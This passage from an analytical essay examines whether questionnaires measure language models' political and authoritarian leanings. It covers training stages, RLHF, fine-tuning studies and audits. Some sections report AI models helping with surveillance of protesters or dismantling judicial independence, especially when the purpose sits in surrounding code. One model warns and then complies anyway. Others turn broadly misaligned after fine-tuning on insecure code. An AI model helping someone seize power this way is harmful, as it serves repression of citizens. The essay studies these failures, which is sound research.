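Noise can't explain why the finished model agrees with authoritarian positions more often than chance, but a general tendency to agree with statements may. Four of the 15 questionnaires have no reversed statements, so a model that agreed with everything would score 100% on those and about 50% on the others if they were evenly balanced, or roughly 63% overall. This tendency would also help reconcile the result with Olmo's liberal stances on policy, since a test that includes negations penalises indiscriminate agreement. Comparing Olmo's answers to the plain and reversed statements would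 show whether this explanation is right, and Einwiller's team has released the data.

The aggression scores give another reason for doubt. On the five scales that measure the components separately, the final model took the authoritarian side on 59.7% (53.3 to 63.3) of the aggression statements when it had to pick an option, but on an estimated 0% (0 to 13.6) when it answered the same statements in free text. The base model's figures were 49.6% when picking an option and 11.8% in free text. The final model often picks "agree" for harsh statements but hardly ever argues for them. But the free-text figure doesn't show that training removed the underlying disposition, because suppressing it would produce the same result.

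On conventionalism, by contrast, the final model took the conventional side in about half of both kinds of answer (54.3% and 50.8%), though the free-text estimate is very uncertain (interval 20% to 100%).

The free-text intervals are so wide because of how the researchers corrected for errors in the judging. The judge models, which caught only 38% of authoritarian answers, also wrongly flagged 3% of the others. If the judges flag a share p̂, the corrected estimate is

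p = (p̂ − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03)

so every percentage point of change in what the judges flag becomes almost three points in the estimate. The fall from 42.9 to 30.6 after supervised fine-tuning is much too small to interpret. The base model also failed to give a usable free-text answer to 24% of the statements, compared with 2% to 4% for the later versions.

The base version declined to choose an action in the scenarios more than 80% of the time, so its result is hardly usable. The three later versions chose authoritarian actions about a quarter of the time, well below the 40% expected by chance.

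The ordinary writing tasks, such as drafting a policy statement, are useful for this comparison because noise should affect them in the other direction. Incoherent text doesn't usually endorse anything, so training that only made a base model more coherent would raise its rate of authoritarian texts. The rate instead fell from 2.5% to 1.2%, then stayed about the same. If the fall is real, it reflects some change in content. But with 1,000 prompts, it amounts to about a dozen texts, and the intervals overlap, so there may have been no change.

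The finished Olmo 3.1 32B, a larger model from the same developer, had a rate of 31.4% when picking options. That is more than 20 points below the finished 7B model, a difference over twice as large as the gap between the 7B model's base and final versions. Training stage would therefore predict a model's questionnaire score less well than which of the two Olmo models it was.

### What preference training could do

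Many people attribute chatbots' politics to preference training, and there is a plausible mechanism for this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the second model that learns people's choices, called a reward model, gives every answer a score r. Developers usually fit these scores so that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

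The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose a left-leaning answer scores 0.2 higher than a right-leaning one, which means judges would prefer it 55% of the time, and suppose the model starts out giving each answer equally often. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the left-leaning answer by 7.4, so the model ends up giving it 88% of the time. DPO aims at the same result. Real training normally stops short of it, so the actual shift would be smaller, but a slight preference among the judges can still become a strong one in the model.

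This can happen even when the judges have no political motives. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models to tell true statements from false ones. The models tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones. Existing open reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left, and larger models leaned further.

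One explanation is that the left-leaning statements resembled the true ones, perhaps in tone or subject. Another is that the reward model may have acquired its leaning in pre-training, since reward models usually start as language models. In that case, preference training would strengthen a leaning that came from the pre-training text, and both stages would contribute to the result.

A reward model's score for a bare political statement is also only indirect evidence of how training changes a chatbot. Many chatbots answer political questions by laying out both sides, and a reward model may score that higher than either partisan statement. Comparing a model before and after preference training is a more direct test. In Olmo 3, the authoritarian rate when picking options went from 51.3% to 51.6%, and none of the four measures in AuAu changed clearly. The final round of reinforcement learning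 didn't clearly change them either, as one would expect if its data was mostly mathematics and code, as Ceron and colleagues describe it.

This is evidence that preference training doesn't always move a model's politics, but it is weak evidence about models from companies that use many human judges. Those companies' preference data may have a political leaning that Olmo's lacks, and they rarely publish it.

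Preference training may have made Olmo follow an authoritarian instruction more readily. The covert system prompt that Einwiller's team wrote moved the base model's free-text answers by 0.35 on a scale from −1 to +1. The shift was 0.20 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.48 in the final model, and the intervals for these last three don't overlap. This suggests that the later stages made Olmo better at following its system prompt, including instructions to produce propaganda. However, the trend didn't appear when the model answered by picking an option, where all four shifts were between 0.25 and 0.31.

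### Steadier answers that still depend on wording

Post-training clearly made Olmo more consistent from one run to the next. Aldahoul and colleagues expect something similar in models generally. They list RLHF among the things that encourage models to give answers that sound reasonable and fit with each other. Studies of personality questionnaires also report steadier self-ratings in tuned models.

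An older result seems to contradict this. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, gave nine models survey questions with two kinds of change. Some changes, such as replacing "not allow" with "forbid", are known to affect people's answers, while others, such as typing errors, hardly do. The models generally didn't respond as people do, and those trained with RLHF were the least human-like, often reacting to the trivial changes.

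Both findings can be true, because post-training could work like lowering the temperature, which makes answers more consistent between runs but increases the differences between wordings. The log-odds of agreeing are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of agreeing. Suppose a base model's log-odds are 0.1 for a statement and −0.1 for the same statement with a typing error. It agrees 52% of the time without the error and 48% with it, so its answers look random and the error appears to make no difference. If post-training multiplies the log-odds by 20, the model agrees 88% of the time without the error and 12% with it, so its answers are much more consistent between runs but also much more sensitive to the error.

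Reruns are a risky measure of stability even if post-training doesn't work exactly like this. Debevc's team split the variation in scores into variation between reruns of one prompt and variation between prompts, and the same split would be a good test here. If post-training only removes noise, variation between reruns should shrink across the four versions of Olmo 3 while variation between prompts stays about the same. If it strengthens whatever slight preference each prompt happens to produce, variation between prompts should grow.

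## How fine-tuning on particular texts shifts the answers

Olmo 3's training stages differ in too many ways to show which texts changed its answers. Fine-tuning on a small dataset allows a cleaner test. A researcher gives a finished model a questionnaire, trains it further on a few hundred or a few thousand chosen examples, and gives it the same questionnaire again. Only the extra training differs between the two rounds, so it must have caused any change larger than chance variation.

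Many of these studies use a cheap method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists mostly of large grids of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W as it is and learns a small correction to add to it. Leaving out a scaling constant, the new matrix is

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A might have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. W then contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many.

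A before-and-after comparison can't show which feature of the training text mattered, because any further training might disturb a model's answers. For that, a researcher needs a second copy of the model, trained on text that lacks the feature but is otherwise similar. The effect of the feature is

(score after target text − original score) − (score after control text − original score)

which is just the difference between the two tuned models. Suppose a model moves three points towards authoritarianism after training on a dictator's speeches, and two points after training on a physicist's speeches. Only one point is due to what makes the dictator's speeches different.

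### Tuning a model towards a political side

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) tried to push two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to the right or the left. Their right-leaning dataset had 9,000 examples from Truth Social, a social network with a conservative audience, and their left-leaning one had 11,000 from Reddit. A larger model filtered the posts and wrote an instruction that each post could plausibly answer. The team also made smaller DPO datasets that paired an answer from the desired side with one from the opposite side.

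The models took the Political Compass Test (PCT) at intervals during training, and their positions were plotted on its chart. Llama's position moved in the intended direction with either dataset, and Mistral's moved right with the right-leaning one. Because the two datasets moved Llama in opposite directions, the training process alone can't explain the result. Training on unstructured text without the added instructions worked poorly.

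A fine-tuned model's description of its own ideology didn't always match its opinions. After training on left-leaning posts, Mistral called public education a fundamental right, but when asked about its ideology, it described itself as a libertarian who believed in the rule of law. The version trained on right-leaning posts called itself a conservative.

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, used five positions, from progressive left to conservative right, instead of two. Their training data included statements by US politicians, whom they sorted by the bills each had co-sponsored. They wanted to know whether models would adopt an ideology or only imitate it superficially, as they thought prompted models did. So they compared three small models instructed to hold a position with the same models after fine-tuning.

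On the PCT, the average gap between progressive-left and centrist versions grew from 2.4 points with prompting to 7.4 after fine-tuning. Neighbouring positions remained hard to distinguish. The progressive-left and left-wing versions differed by only about one point on the economic axis, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A model that keeps its position without being told which one to take is doing more than following a prompt. However, the training examples included a message telling the model that it had "a strong and unwavering political ideology" and must never deviate from it. If the questionnaires included the same message, the models may have learned to act like ideologues whenever they saw it. Testing them without the message would help show whether this happened.

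Paschalides and colleagues also ran a test that was closer to behaviour. Each model decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills in the US Congress, and the researchers turned its choices into an ideology score from 0 to 1, as they had done for the politicians. They conclude that fine-tuning beat prompting here too, but their figures only weakly support this. Of the 15 combinations of model and position, seven scored within one standard deviation of the real politicians with prompting alone, and seven after fine-tuning.

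The two extremes even moved closer together on the bills, where the average gap between them fell from 0.75 to 0.58. On the Political Coordinates test, another questionnaire, the gap between the same extremes had grown from 4 points to 28. This may be partly because the models were told the party of each bill's sponsor, so a model prompted to act as a conservative could do well by backing Republicans' bills. Still, a large shift on a questionnaire doesn't necessarily produce a similar shift in a more practical task.

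### Spillover from one subject to another

Training on one political topic can also change a model's answers on others. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small models on left- or right-leaning answers about one of six topics: crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. A model trained on right-leaning answers about race, for example, also moved right on the economy.

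They looked for the cause in the models' neurons, units whose activation rises and falls as the model processes text. For each topic, they ran the left-tuned and right-tuned versions on the same text and measured how differently each neuron behaved:

D = √(Σ(a_right − a_left)² / T)

Here a_right and a_left are the neuron's activations in the two versions, and the sum runs over the T word fragments in the responses. Neurons with a high D on all six topics, about 4.35% of the total, were "general political neurons". Another 0.65% or so had a high D on only some topics.

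To test whether these neurons affect political answers, the team copied the neurons' activations from a right-tuned model into the original model while it was writing. Copying the general neurons' activations moved the original model's answers to the right on every topic, while copying the topic-specific neurons' activations mainly affected answers on the matching topic. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the activations directly and saw the answers change.

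To limit spillover, they froze the general neurons during fine-tuning, which reduced it by an average of 20%. About four-fifths of the spillover remained, so either these neurons are only part of the mechanism or others take over when they are frozen.

Spillover can occur even when the training text doesn't look partisan. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on each set, then asked them about other subjects, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. On average, the right-tuned model moved 0.19 to the right on the judge's scale and the left-tuned model moved 0.17 to the left. A multiple-choice version, which needed no judge, showed the same pattern.

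Training on the balanced answers also moved the model slightly to the right, so a researcher who trained it only on the right-leaning answers would have overestimated the effect of their slant.

Practical datasets had similar effects. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on fifty polished answers to workplace questions, which tended to explain individual complaints in structural terms, moved it about 90% as far left as fine-tuning on the left-leaning economics did. On an existing set of public opinion questions, the economics models moved in the expected directions, but only slightly.

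Graham and colleagues think GPT-4.1 infers what kind of person would give the training answers, then answers other questions as that person. Putting five of the training examples in a prompt shifted the model's answers in the same direction as fine-tuning did, but usually less far on subjects outside economics. This suggests that GPT-4.1 already associated certain economic views with views on other subjects, and that fine-tuning strengthened that association.

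Some of the association may reflect little more than the double meanings of "left" and "right". The models also differed on choices that aren't political. The right-tuned models preferred turning right at a fork in the road and stirring clockwise, while the left-tuned ones preferred turning left and stirring counterclockwise.

### Political subjects and political voices

Kamal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on neutral text changed models' scores about as often as fine-tuning on political text. They fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, one neutral and one political for each of four tasks: classification, conversation, question answering and summarisation. Across both axes of the PCT, the neutral datasets significantly changed the scores in 26 of 32 comparisons, and the political ones in 24.

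The researchers call this surprising, partly because their method alters so few of a model's parameters. But PoliTune shifted its models' political answers with the same kind of method, so a small update doesn't guarantee a small political effect. Random variation between training runs is an unlikely explanation, because the scores hardly differed when the team trained each model three times on one of the neutral datasets.

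A more likely explanation is an answering habit like those that distort base models' scores. A model fine-tuned to summarise scientific papers may pick the first option more often or answer more statements at random. Kamal's team had to discard tests because some tuned models couldn't answer every statement, which suggests that fine-tuning had damaged those models' ability to take the test.

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of data. He trained one copy of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies' political answers differed substantially from the original model's, but usually in similar ways.

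An informal experiment posted on an online forum seems to contradict these results. The experimenter took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. A model rated almost all of the rewritten excerpts politically neutral. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 scored significantly more authoritarian on the PCT. Mixing in an equal amount of the original text reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

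Kamal and colleagues changed the subject of the training text from neutral to political, but didn't choose political text that argued for one side or sounded like one kind of speaker. The forum experiment kept the subject the same and changed only the voice. So text about politics may have no consistent effect, while text about beetles and finches could make a model more authoritarian if it sounds like a politician known for demanding order and strength.

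As a rough illustration, suppose a model assigns some probability to writing like author A and the rest to writing like author B. By Bayes' rule, each training example x multiplies the odds of A by P(x | A) / P(x | B), the probability that A would write it divided by the probability that B would. If A is 5% more likely than B to write each of 200 excerpts, the odds grow by a factor of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If half of the excerpts favour A by that factor and half favour B, the effects cancel, even if the texts are strongly political. Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule this closely, but the example shows why a slight but consistent lean in the training texts can shift a model more than strong opinions from both sides.

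An experiment by Graham and colleagues supports the idea that the voice of the training text matters. They rewrote scientifically accurate answers about food safety in the style of a wellness magazine, keeping the facts the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1's credulity about health rose by 0.49 after training on the rewritten answers, but fell slightly after training on the originals. In the economics experiment, rewriting the answers in the usual chatbot tone weakened the political shift.

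The forum result still needs replication because it used only one model and one famous voice. The rewriting may also have added boasts or insults that convey an attitude, even though no single excerpt counts as political. Rewriting the same essay in the voice of a blunt but apolitical celebrity, such as a boxer or a chef, would help show whether Trump's politics or just an aggressive tone caused the shift.

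### When a score reaches the ceiling

Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers so much that the questionnaire stops working. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) studied models trained on insecure code, a kind of training that can make a model harmful in general. They used a questionnaire of 30 statements, each rated from 0 to 5, covering five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One statement, that all children need to learn respect for authority, closely resembles the F-scale statement about obedience.

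Before this training, the models rated care and fairness above authority and purity. Afterward, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rated all five concerns highly. Qwen3 showed a weaker form of this tendency, while Qwen3.5 still rated some concerns clearly higher than others. Costa and Vicente write in the abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, that the tuned models' answers converge near the top of the scale.

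A higher authority score alone doesn't show that insecure code made these models more authoritarian, because a model that gives high ratings to everything will score high whatever its attitude. Automatic fives pull a score towards 5, just as random answers pull it towards the chance level.

Suppose a model's real averages are 4.5 for care and 2 for authority. If 80% of its answers become fives regardless of the statement, it scores 4.9 for care and 4.4 for authority. The authority score more than doubles, although the other 20% of answers haven't changed.

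The care and fairness scores are also evidence against the idea that training on insecure code gave the models a new authoritarian attitude. Those scores stayed high after the training, but they fell sharply when the researchers had the original models play cruel characters, including a school principal who rules by fear.

After training on insecure code, some of GPT-4o's repeated answers also varied too much to reflect a lasting attitude. The researchers asked the models each question ten times as each of 100 characters, with almost no randomness in the sampling. GPT-4o's answers to the same question as the same character ranged over at least four of the scale's five points in 109 of 3,000 cases after training on insecure code, in two cases after training on secure code, and in none before training.

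GPT-4o could still use the scale. In a control task, it looked up numbers from 0 to 5 in a table and returned them in the questionnaire's format, with no mistakes in 300 attempts. Costa and Vicente propose that the training damages a model's ability to represent distinct characters, including its default assistant. Training on secure code also raised the share of GPT-4o's role-played answers at either end of the scale, from 19% to 48%, compared with 73% after insecure code.

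DeepSeek-V3.1 is the clearest example of an invalid measurement. After training on insecure code, it gave the highest rating in 75% of its role-played answers, up from 32%, and it replied to most ordinary questions with code. The ICML abstract includes this model's results, but the revised paper excludes them because training on secure code had damaged the model almost as badly.

A ceiling effect might also help explain why, in the study by Vaugrante's team, fine-tuning on insecure code sometimes moved moral questionnaire scores and self-ratings in opposite directions. Reversed statements would reveal such an effect, since a model that always gives the highest rating would agree with those too.

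### Changing the answers without changing the conduct

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can change a model's political self-reports, whether or not anyone intends it. How much its other behavior changes seems to depend on what the examples train it to do.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes models trained only on the letters of multiple-choice survey answers. Training on almost any topic also brought the models' answers on other topics closer to the target, but their free-text answers were not discernibly different from those of the original models. The researchers did not find this surprising, since nothing in the training taught the models to write differently.

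Training on prose can also change how a model treats people. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes an experiment that trained copies of Qwen3-8B on matched political text from Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. It measured the models' receptiveness to users in debates rather than with a questionnaire. The original model and the Wikipedia version were more receptive to left-wing users, while the Grokipedia version was more receptive to right-wing ones.

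A developer could therefore train a chatbot on multiple-choice answers until it rejected every statement on an authoritarianism scale, and the policing plans it wrote could still include the same curfews and bans as before.

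## Whether self-reports match political behaviour

People ask chatbots to draft speeches, explain bills or recommend policies, so a model's questionnaire score matters to them mainly if it predicts how the model handles such requests. Psychologists use the term predictive validity for how well a test score predicts separately measured behaviour.

A model's political behaviour can include the essays it writes, the advice it gives, the leaders it praises and the requests it helps with. Some of this behaviour is close to answering a survey, such as saying whether it approves of a president. But a model can also act politically without expressing an opinion, for example by writing software for tracking protesters.

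Researchers usually give many models both a questionnaire and a behavioural test, then compute the correlation between the two sets of results. The correlation depends on how the models compare with one another, not on how high the percentages are. Suppose three models agree with 20%, 30% and 50% of authoritarian statements, and 2%, 3% and 5% of their essays, respectively, contain authoritarian views. The essay percentages are much lower, but the correlation is 1 because each is a tenth of that model's questionnaire percentage. The questionnaire therefore still predicts which models write more of these essays. So the low rate of authoritarian content in AuAu's ordinary writing tasks is not by itself evidence against its questionnaires.

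### Authoritarian answers and authoritarian writing

AuAu directly tests whether models' self-reported authoritarianism predicts their behaviour. Einwiller and colleagues used the 14 finished models in their sample, leaving out the three earlier versions of Olmo 3. For the writing tasks, they drew 1,000 prompts from IssueBench, a collection of realistic requests about political issues, such as a request to write a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics. None of the chosen prompts asked for a particular viewpoint. They fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 4 to judge whether each text expressed authoritarian aggression, submission or conventionalism without criticising them enough.

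They then correlated each model's rate of authoritarian texts with its rate on the three more artificial tests.

| Test | Median correlation with the writing tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires, picking an option | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |
| Questionnaires, free text | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| Scenarios, choosing an action | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |

When they had to pick an option, Olmo 3.1 32B and Grok 4.1 Fast took the authoritarian side about equally often, in 31.4% and 29.0% of answers. In free text, the estimates were 28.0% for Olmo and 52.4% for Grok. In the writing tasks, they were 1.2% and 7.7%. Grok thus produced about six times as many authoritarian texts as Olmo, which their forced-choice answers alone would not have suggested.

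With only 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a study of this size would usually miss a moderate link. Einwiller and colleagues write that the closed answers, in which a model had to pick an option, "showed no predictive validity", which is too strong, because the interval for those answers runs from a moderate negative correlation to a fairly strong positive one. The free-text interval only just excludes zero. Free text is probably the better predictor, but the two intervals overlap from 0.02 to 0.61, so this is not established.

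A few unusual models may account for much of the free-text correlation. Grok 4.1 Fast, EuroLLM 9B and GigaChat had the highest free-text rates, between 52% and 79%, and the researchers identify the same three as expressing more authoritarianism than the others. If three models scored three standard deviations above the rest on both measures, the correlation across all 14 would be about 0.6 even with no relationship among the other 11. In that case, a free-text questionnaire would be useless for ranking ordinary models but good for finding outliers, which might be enough for an auditor.

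The judging could also inflate the correlation. Gemma 4 was one of the three judges of the free-text answers, and its fine-tuned copy judged the writing tasks. If Gemma tends to rate a model's style as authoritarian, that model would score high on both. The scenario result is some evidence against this, because the model picks from a list of actions without a judge, but the interval for that result includes zero.

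The researchers also tried to predict each model's rate of authoritarian texts from its results on all three artificial tests, using a formula fitted to the other 13 models. The predictions were off by 1.3 percentage points on average, a large error when the true rates range only from about 1% to 7.7%. The formula explained about 35% of the differences between models (interval −11% to 67%, where a negative value means that guessing the average would have been better). Einwiller and colleagues conclude that the realistic tasks are necessary for anyone who needs precision.

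### Changing the self-report to see if the behaviour follows

To find out whether a model's behaviour changes when its self-report does, a researcher has to change the self-report on purpose and then check the behaviour. Comparing different models can't show this. The closest controlled experiment of this kind measured personality rather than political attitudes.

The researchers gave language models questionnaires on five personality traits and on self-regulation, then tested the same models on tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. In pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned ones gave more stable self-ratings, and the correlations between their traits were closer to those found in people. But these ratings still predicted behaviour on the tasks poorly. Only about a quarter of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and only about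 half of those went in the direction found in people, roughly what chance would produce. The largest models matched the human pattern more often, but not consistently.

The team then told the models to be agreeable. Self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy changed only slightly, and not in a consistent direction. Giving the models a self-regulation persona likewise raised their self-rated self-regulation but did not reliably change how much risk they took.

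This is fairly good evidence that an instruction can change how a model describes itself without changing related behaviour. It is less clear whether sycophancy is related closely enough to agreeableness. A model can be warm and cooperative and still tell a user that an answer is wrong, so it could follow the instruction fully without becoming sycophantic. The result might not carry over to politics, because an authoritarianism scale and a policing plan have much more subject matter in common than agreeableness and sycophancy do.

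In a more political test, Debevc and colleagues gave eight models political personas. The models took the Political Compass Test (PCT) and decided whether 13,320 texts were hate speech against one of ten groups, such as women, Muslims or Christians. The personas greatly changed the larger models' PCT scores. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored −7.42 on the economic axis as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire.

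The personas had a modest effect. The average predicted probability of hate speech varied with the assigned ideology, the wording of the persona and the surrounding context, with a standard deviation of between 0.02 and 0.14 for each. These effects were all statistically significant, but with so many predictions almost any real effect would be. In a smaller test, the models judged whether 30 debate topics were positive or negative towards their subject, and agreed most closely with the correct labels when they had no persona or a centrist one.

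The average over all ten groups may hide the political effect that matters most. A right-wing persona might make a model flag more hatred of Christians and less hatred of Muslims, and the two changes would cancel out. The models were also not very good at the task. Without a persona, they scored between 0.48 and 0.77, depending on the model and the group, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. And whether a text is hate speech is supposed to have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the reader's politics, so a model that plays a Marxist convincingly could reasonably give the same labels as it does without a persona.

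### Labelling the news

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for a link between self-reports and behaviour across 26 models, without personas. The models took the PCT and two similar tests, 8 Values and SapplyValues, then placed 1,063 news articles on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. The researchers compared these labels with media-monitoring organisations' ratings, as collected by the news website Ground News.

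No questionnaire score significantly predicted a model's errors. A model's economic position had practically no relationship with its errors on right-leaning articles (p = 0.855). Cultural attitudes came closest to a significant result. The models were generally worse at recognising far-right articles than far-left ones, and this gap was somewhat smaller in models with more culturally progressive scores (p = 0.066). With 26 models, that p-value corresponds to a correlation of about −0.37, and a larger sample could easily confirm the correlation or show that there is none.

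Sakhawat and colleagues describe the result as showing that ideological identity is decoupled from performance. I think the task is too far from political attitudes to support that. The ratings apply to whole news outlets, so a model is marked wrong if it labels a right-wing newspaper's plain report of a flood as neutral. Even where the label fits the article, recognising propaganda takes political knowledge more than political sympathy. Conservative and socialist journalists would probably agree on which newspapers are on the far right.

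The models also tended to label centrist articles as slightly left-leaning. If they labelled articles relative to their own left-leaning position, we would expect them to label centrist articles as right-leaning. This is another sign that the labels reflect something other than the attitudes in the questionnaires.

### Rating leaders and choosing role models

*Democratic or Authoritarian?*, by Guzman Piedrahita's team, focuses more closely on authoritarianism, testing eight models on the F-scale and two other measures. For one, the models answered 39 survey questions about the current leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether they approve of the leader's handling of the economy, and the researchers converted the answers into a score from −1 to +1. For the other, the models named a role model for each of 222 nationalities, and another language model classified any political figures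 among them as democratic or authoritarian.

The table gives the English results for four of the models. F-scale scores run from 1 to 6, with higher scores more authoritarian.

| Model | F-scale | Rating gap in favour of democratic leaders | Authoritarian share of political role models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.89 | 0.15 | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.03 | 0.14 | 35.2% |
| Grok 3 Beta | about 2.7 to 2.9 | 0.24 | 35.0% |
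| Llama 4 Maverick | about 2.7 to 2.9 | 0.15 | 37.0% |

Claude and Gemini rejected the F-scale's statements most firmly, but Grok favoured democratic leaders the most, and the other three models favoured them almost equally. Claude and Grok often refused to rate leaders, so their ratings are less reliable. All four named authoritarian role models at nearly the same rate. Eight models are too few for a meaningful correlation, but these results don't suggest that the F-scale predicts either leader ratings or choice of role models.

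For countries under authoritarian rule, 67.2% of the political figures the models named as role models were authoritarian, which suggests that the models often just name whoever is best known there. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues added a definition making clear that a role model should be a good example to others, the models named fewer authoritarian figures but still named some.

The language of the prompt had a more consistent effect. All eight models scored higher on the F-scale in Mandarin than in English. The share of political role models who were authoritarian rose in seven models, from an average of 35.9% to 42.0%, and the gap in favour of democratic leaders narrowed in six. So the F-scale seems to help predict how one model's behaviour differs between two languages, but not how models differ from each other. Comparing a model with itself could also work for other changes in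 the prompt, and it needs far fewer models than comparing models with each other.

### Why audits disagree about how political the models are

Questionnaires may not reliably show how a model behaves politically. Two audits from 2026 instead examined the answers and texts that people ask models for, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots on political questions. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab promotes as built on conservative principles, did so in 50%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always presented both sides.

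*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study in which six models wrote about 107 political issues before Sweden's 2026 parliamentary election. The 77 writing tasks, which included analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, produced just over 148,000 texts. Researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral on the issue, then compared the results with the Swedish parties' positions. The models favoured no single party and usually ended up near the middle. GPT, the most one-sided model in the Washington Post's test, stood out in the Swedish study for its neutral and balanced texts.

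This is probably partly because "left" means different things in the United States and Sweden. GPT-5.5 supported a single-payer health system and opposed the death penalty, positions that are on the left in American politics but that hardly anyone in Swedish politics would disagree with. A model could therefore look partisan in the United States and moderate in Sweden while giving identical answers in both.

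The two audits also count different things. The Washington Post counted answers that contained arguments from only one side, so an answer that strongly backs a wealth tax but mentions one objection would presumably count as presenting both sides. The Swedish study compared a model's positions with those of whole parties, so a model that sides with the left on taxes and the right on migration can end up in the middle even if every text it writes is one-sided. The Post also asked direct political questions, which invite an opinion, whereas the Swedish team asked for analyses, which invite a survey of the arguments. When the Swedish team asked for a text for or against a proposal, the models largely did so.

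So neither audit has the one true figure for how political chatbots are, because the share of one-sided texts depends on what people ask for. A fair estimate for ordinary use would need a sample of real requests. The Swedish researchers also point out that they tested each model without the earlier conversation that a regular user would have.

The audits' results are more consistent about which model is unusual. In the Washington Post's test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other chatbot, though it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. In the Swedish study, it differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. In AuAu's writing tasks, it had the highest rate of authoritarian texts. The agreement is loose because the audits covered different versions of Grok and different kinds of political content. Still, AuAu's multiple-choice questionnaires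 would not have identified Grok as unusual.

### Requests that would help someone take power

Essays and opinions may matter less than what a model is willing to do for a government or company that wants to escape control. *The Dictatorship Eval*, a newsletter post by Hall, describes a test of five leading models in March 2026. The 138 requests were based on historical authoritarian methods and included building a surveillance system to repress protest and designing a court reform that would end judicial independence while looking like modernisation. Some versions were explicit, while others used euphemisms or spread the request over several messages. In the hardest version, Hall asked for an innocent-looking change to software whose authoritarian purpose was obvious from the rest of the code.

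When the request stated its purpose openly, Claude and GPT refused, Gemini usually refused, and Grok and DeepSeek often helped. All five almost always helped when the same kind of purpose appeared in the surrounding code instead.

Hall had language models score the replies and had not yet checked the scores against human ratings, so the details could change. The contrast between open requests and code is probably too large to be a scoring error. It also makes behaviour hard to predict from a single attitude score, because the same model refuses to help repress dissidents in one conversation and fixes bugs in a system for doing so in another.

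Hall leans towards the explanation that the models don't notice what the code is for, and describes the result as a gap in capability. But Claude sometimes warned that the code looked worrying and then made the change anyway, so failing to notice can't fully explain the result. Developers train coding assistants to finish the task they are given, and that training may outweigh whatever makes the model refuse when the request is made openly.

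Hall's test and AuAu both included DeepSeek V3.2. In AuAu, about 17% of its free-text answers took the authoritarian side (interval 7% to 36%), the second-lowest rate of the 14 finished models. In Hall's test, it helped with most of the open requests. DeepSeek may have learned to argue against authoritarianism without learning to refuse people who want help with it. A developer can train one of these skills without the other, and a questionnaire about attitudes measures only the skill of arguing against authoritarianism.

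### Whether bad questionnaires explain the weak link

A model's answers may match its behaviour poorly just because the questionnaires are bad at measuring political attitudes. If so, there is no valid attitude score to compare with the behaviour.

For example, Sakhawat and colleagues compared the PCT's social axis with the separate scales for authority and cultural progressivism in SapplyValues. Across models, the social axis had a correlation of only 0.027 with the authority scale, but 0.719 with the progressivism scale after they aligned the two scales' directions. Economic scores from different tests had correlations above 0.9. A "libertarian" score on the PCT therefore mostly reflects progressive views on culture, so there is little reason to expect it to predict whether a model would help a government spy on its citizens.

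The short scales based on right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) contain statements that models don't answer consistently enough to form a single score. The mismatch between self-reports and behaviour also isn't limited to authoritarianism. Einwiller and colleagues cite work by Jung and co-authors, which found that questionnaire scores for sexism, racism and morality can fail to match what models do in realistic tasks.

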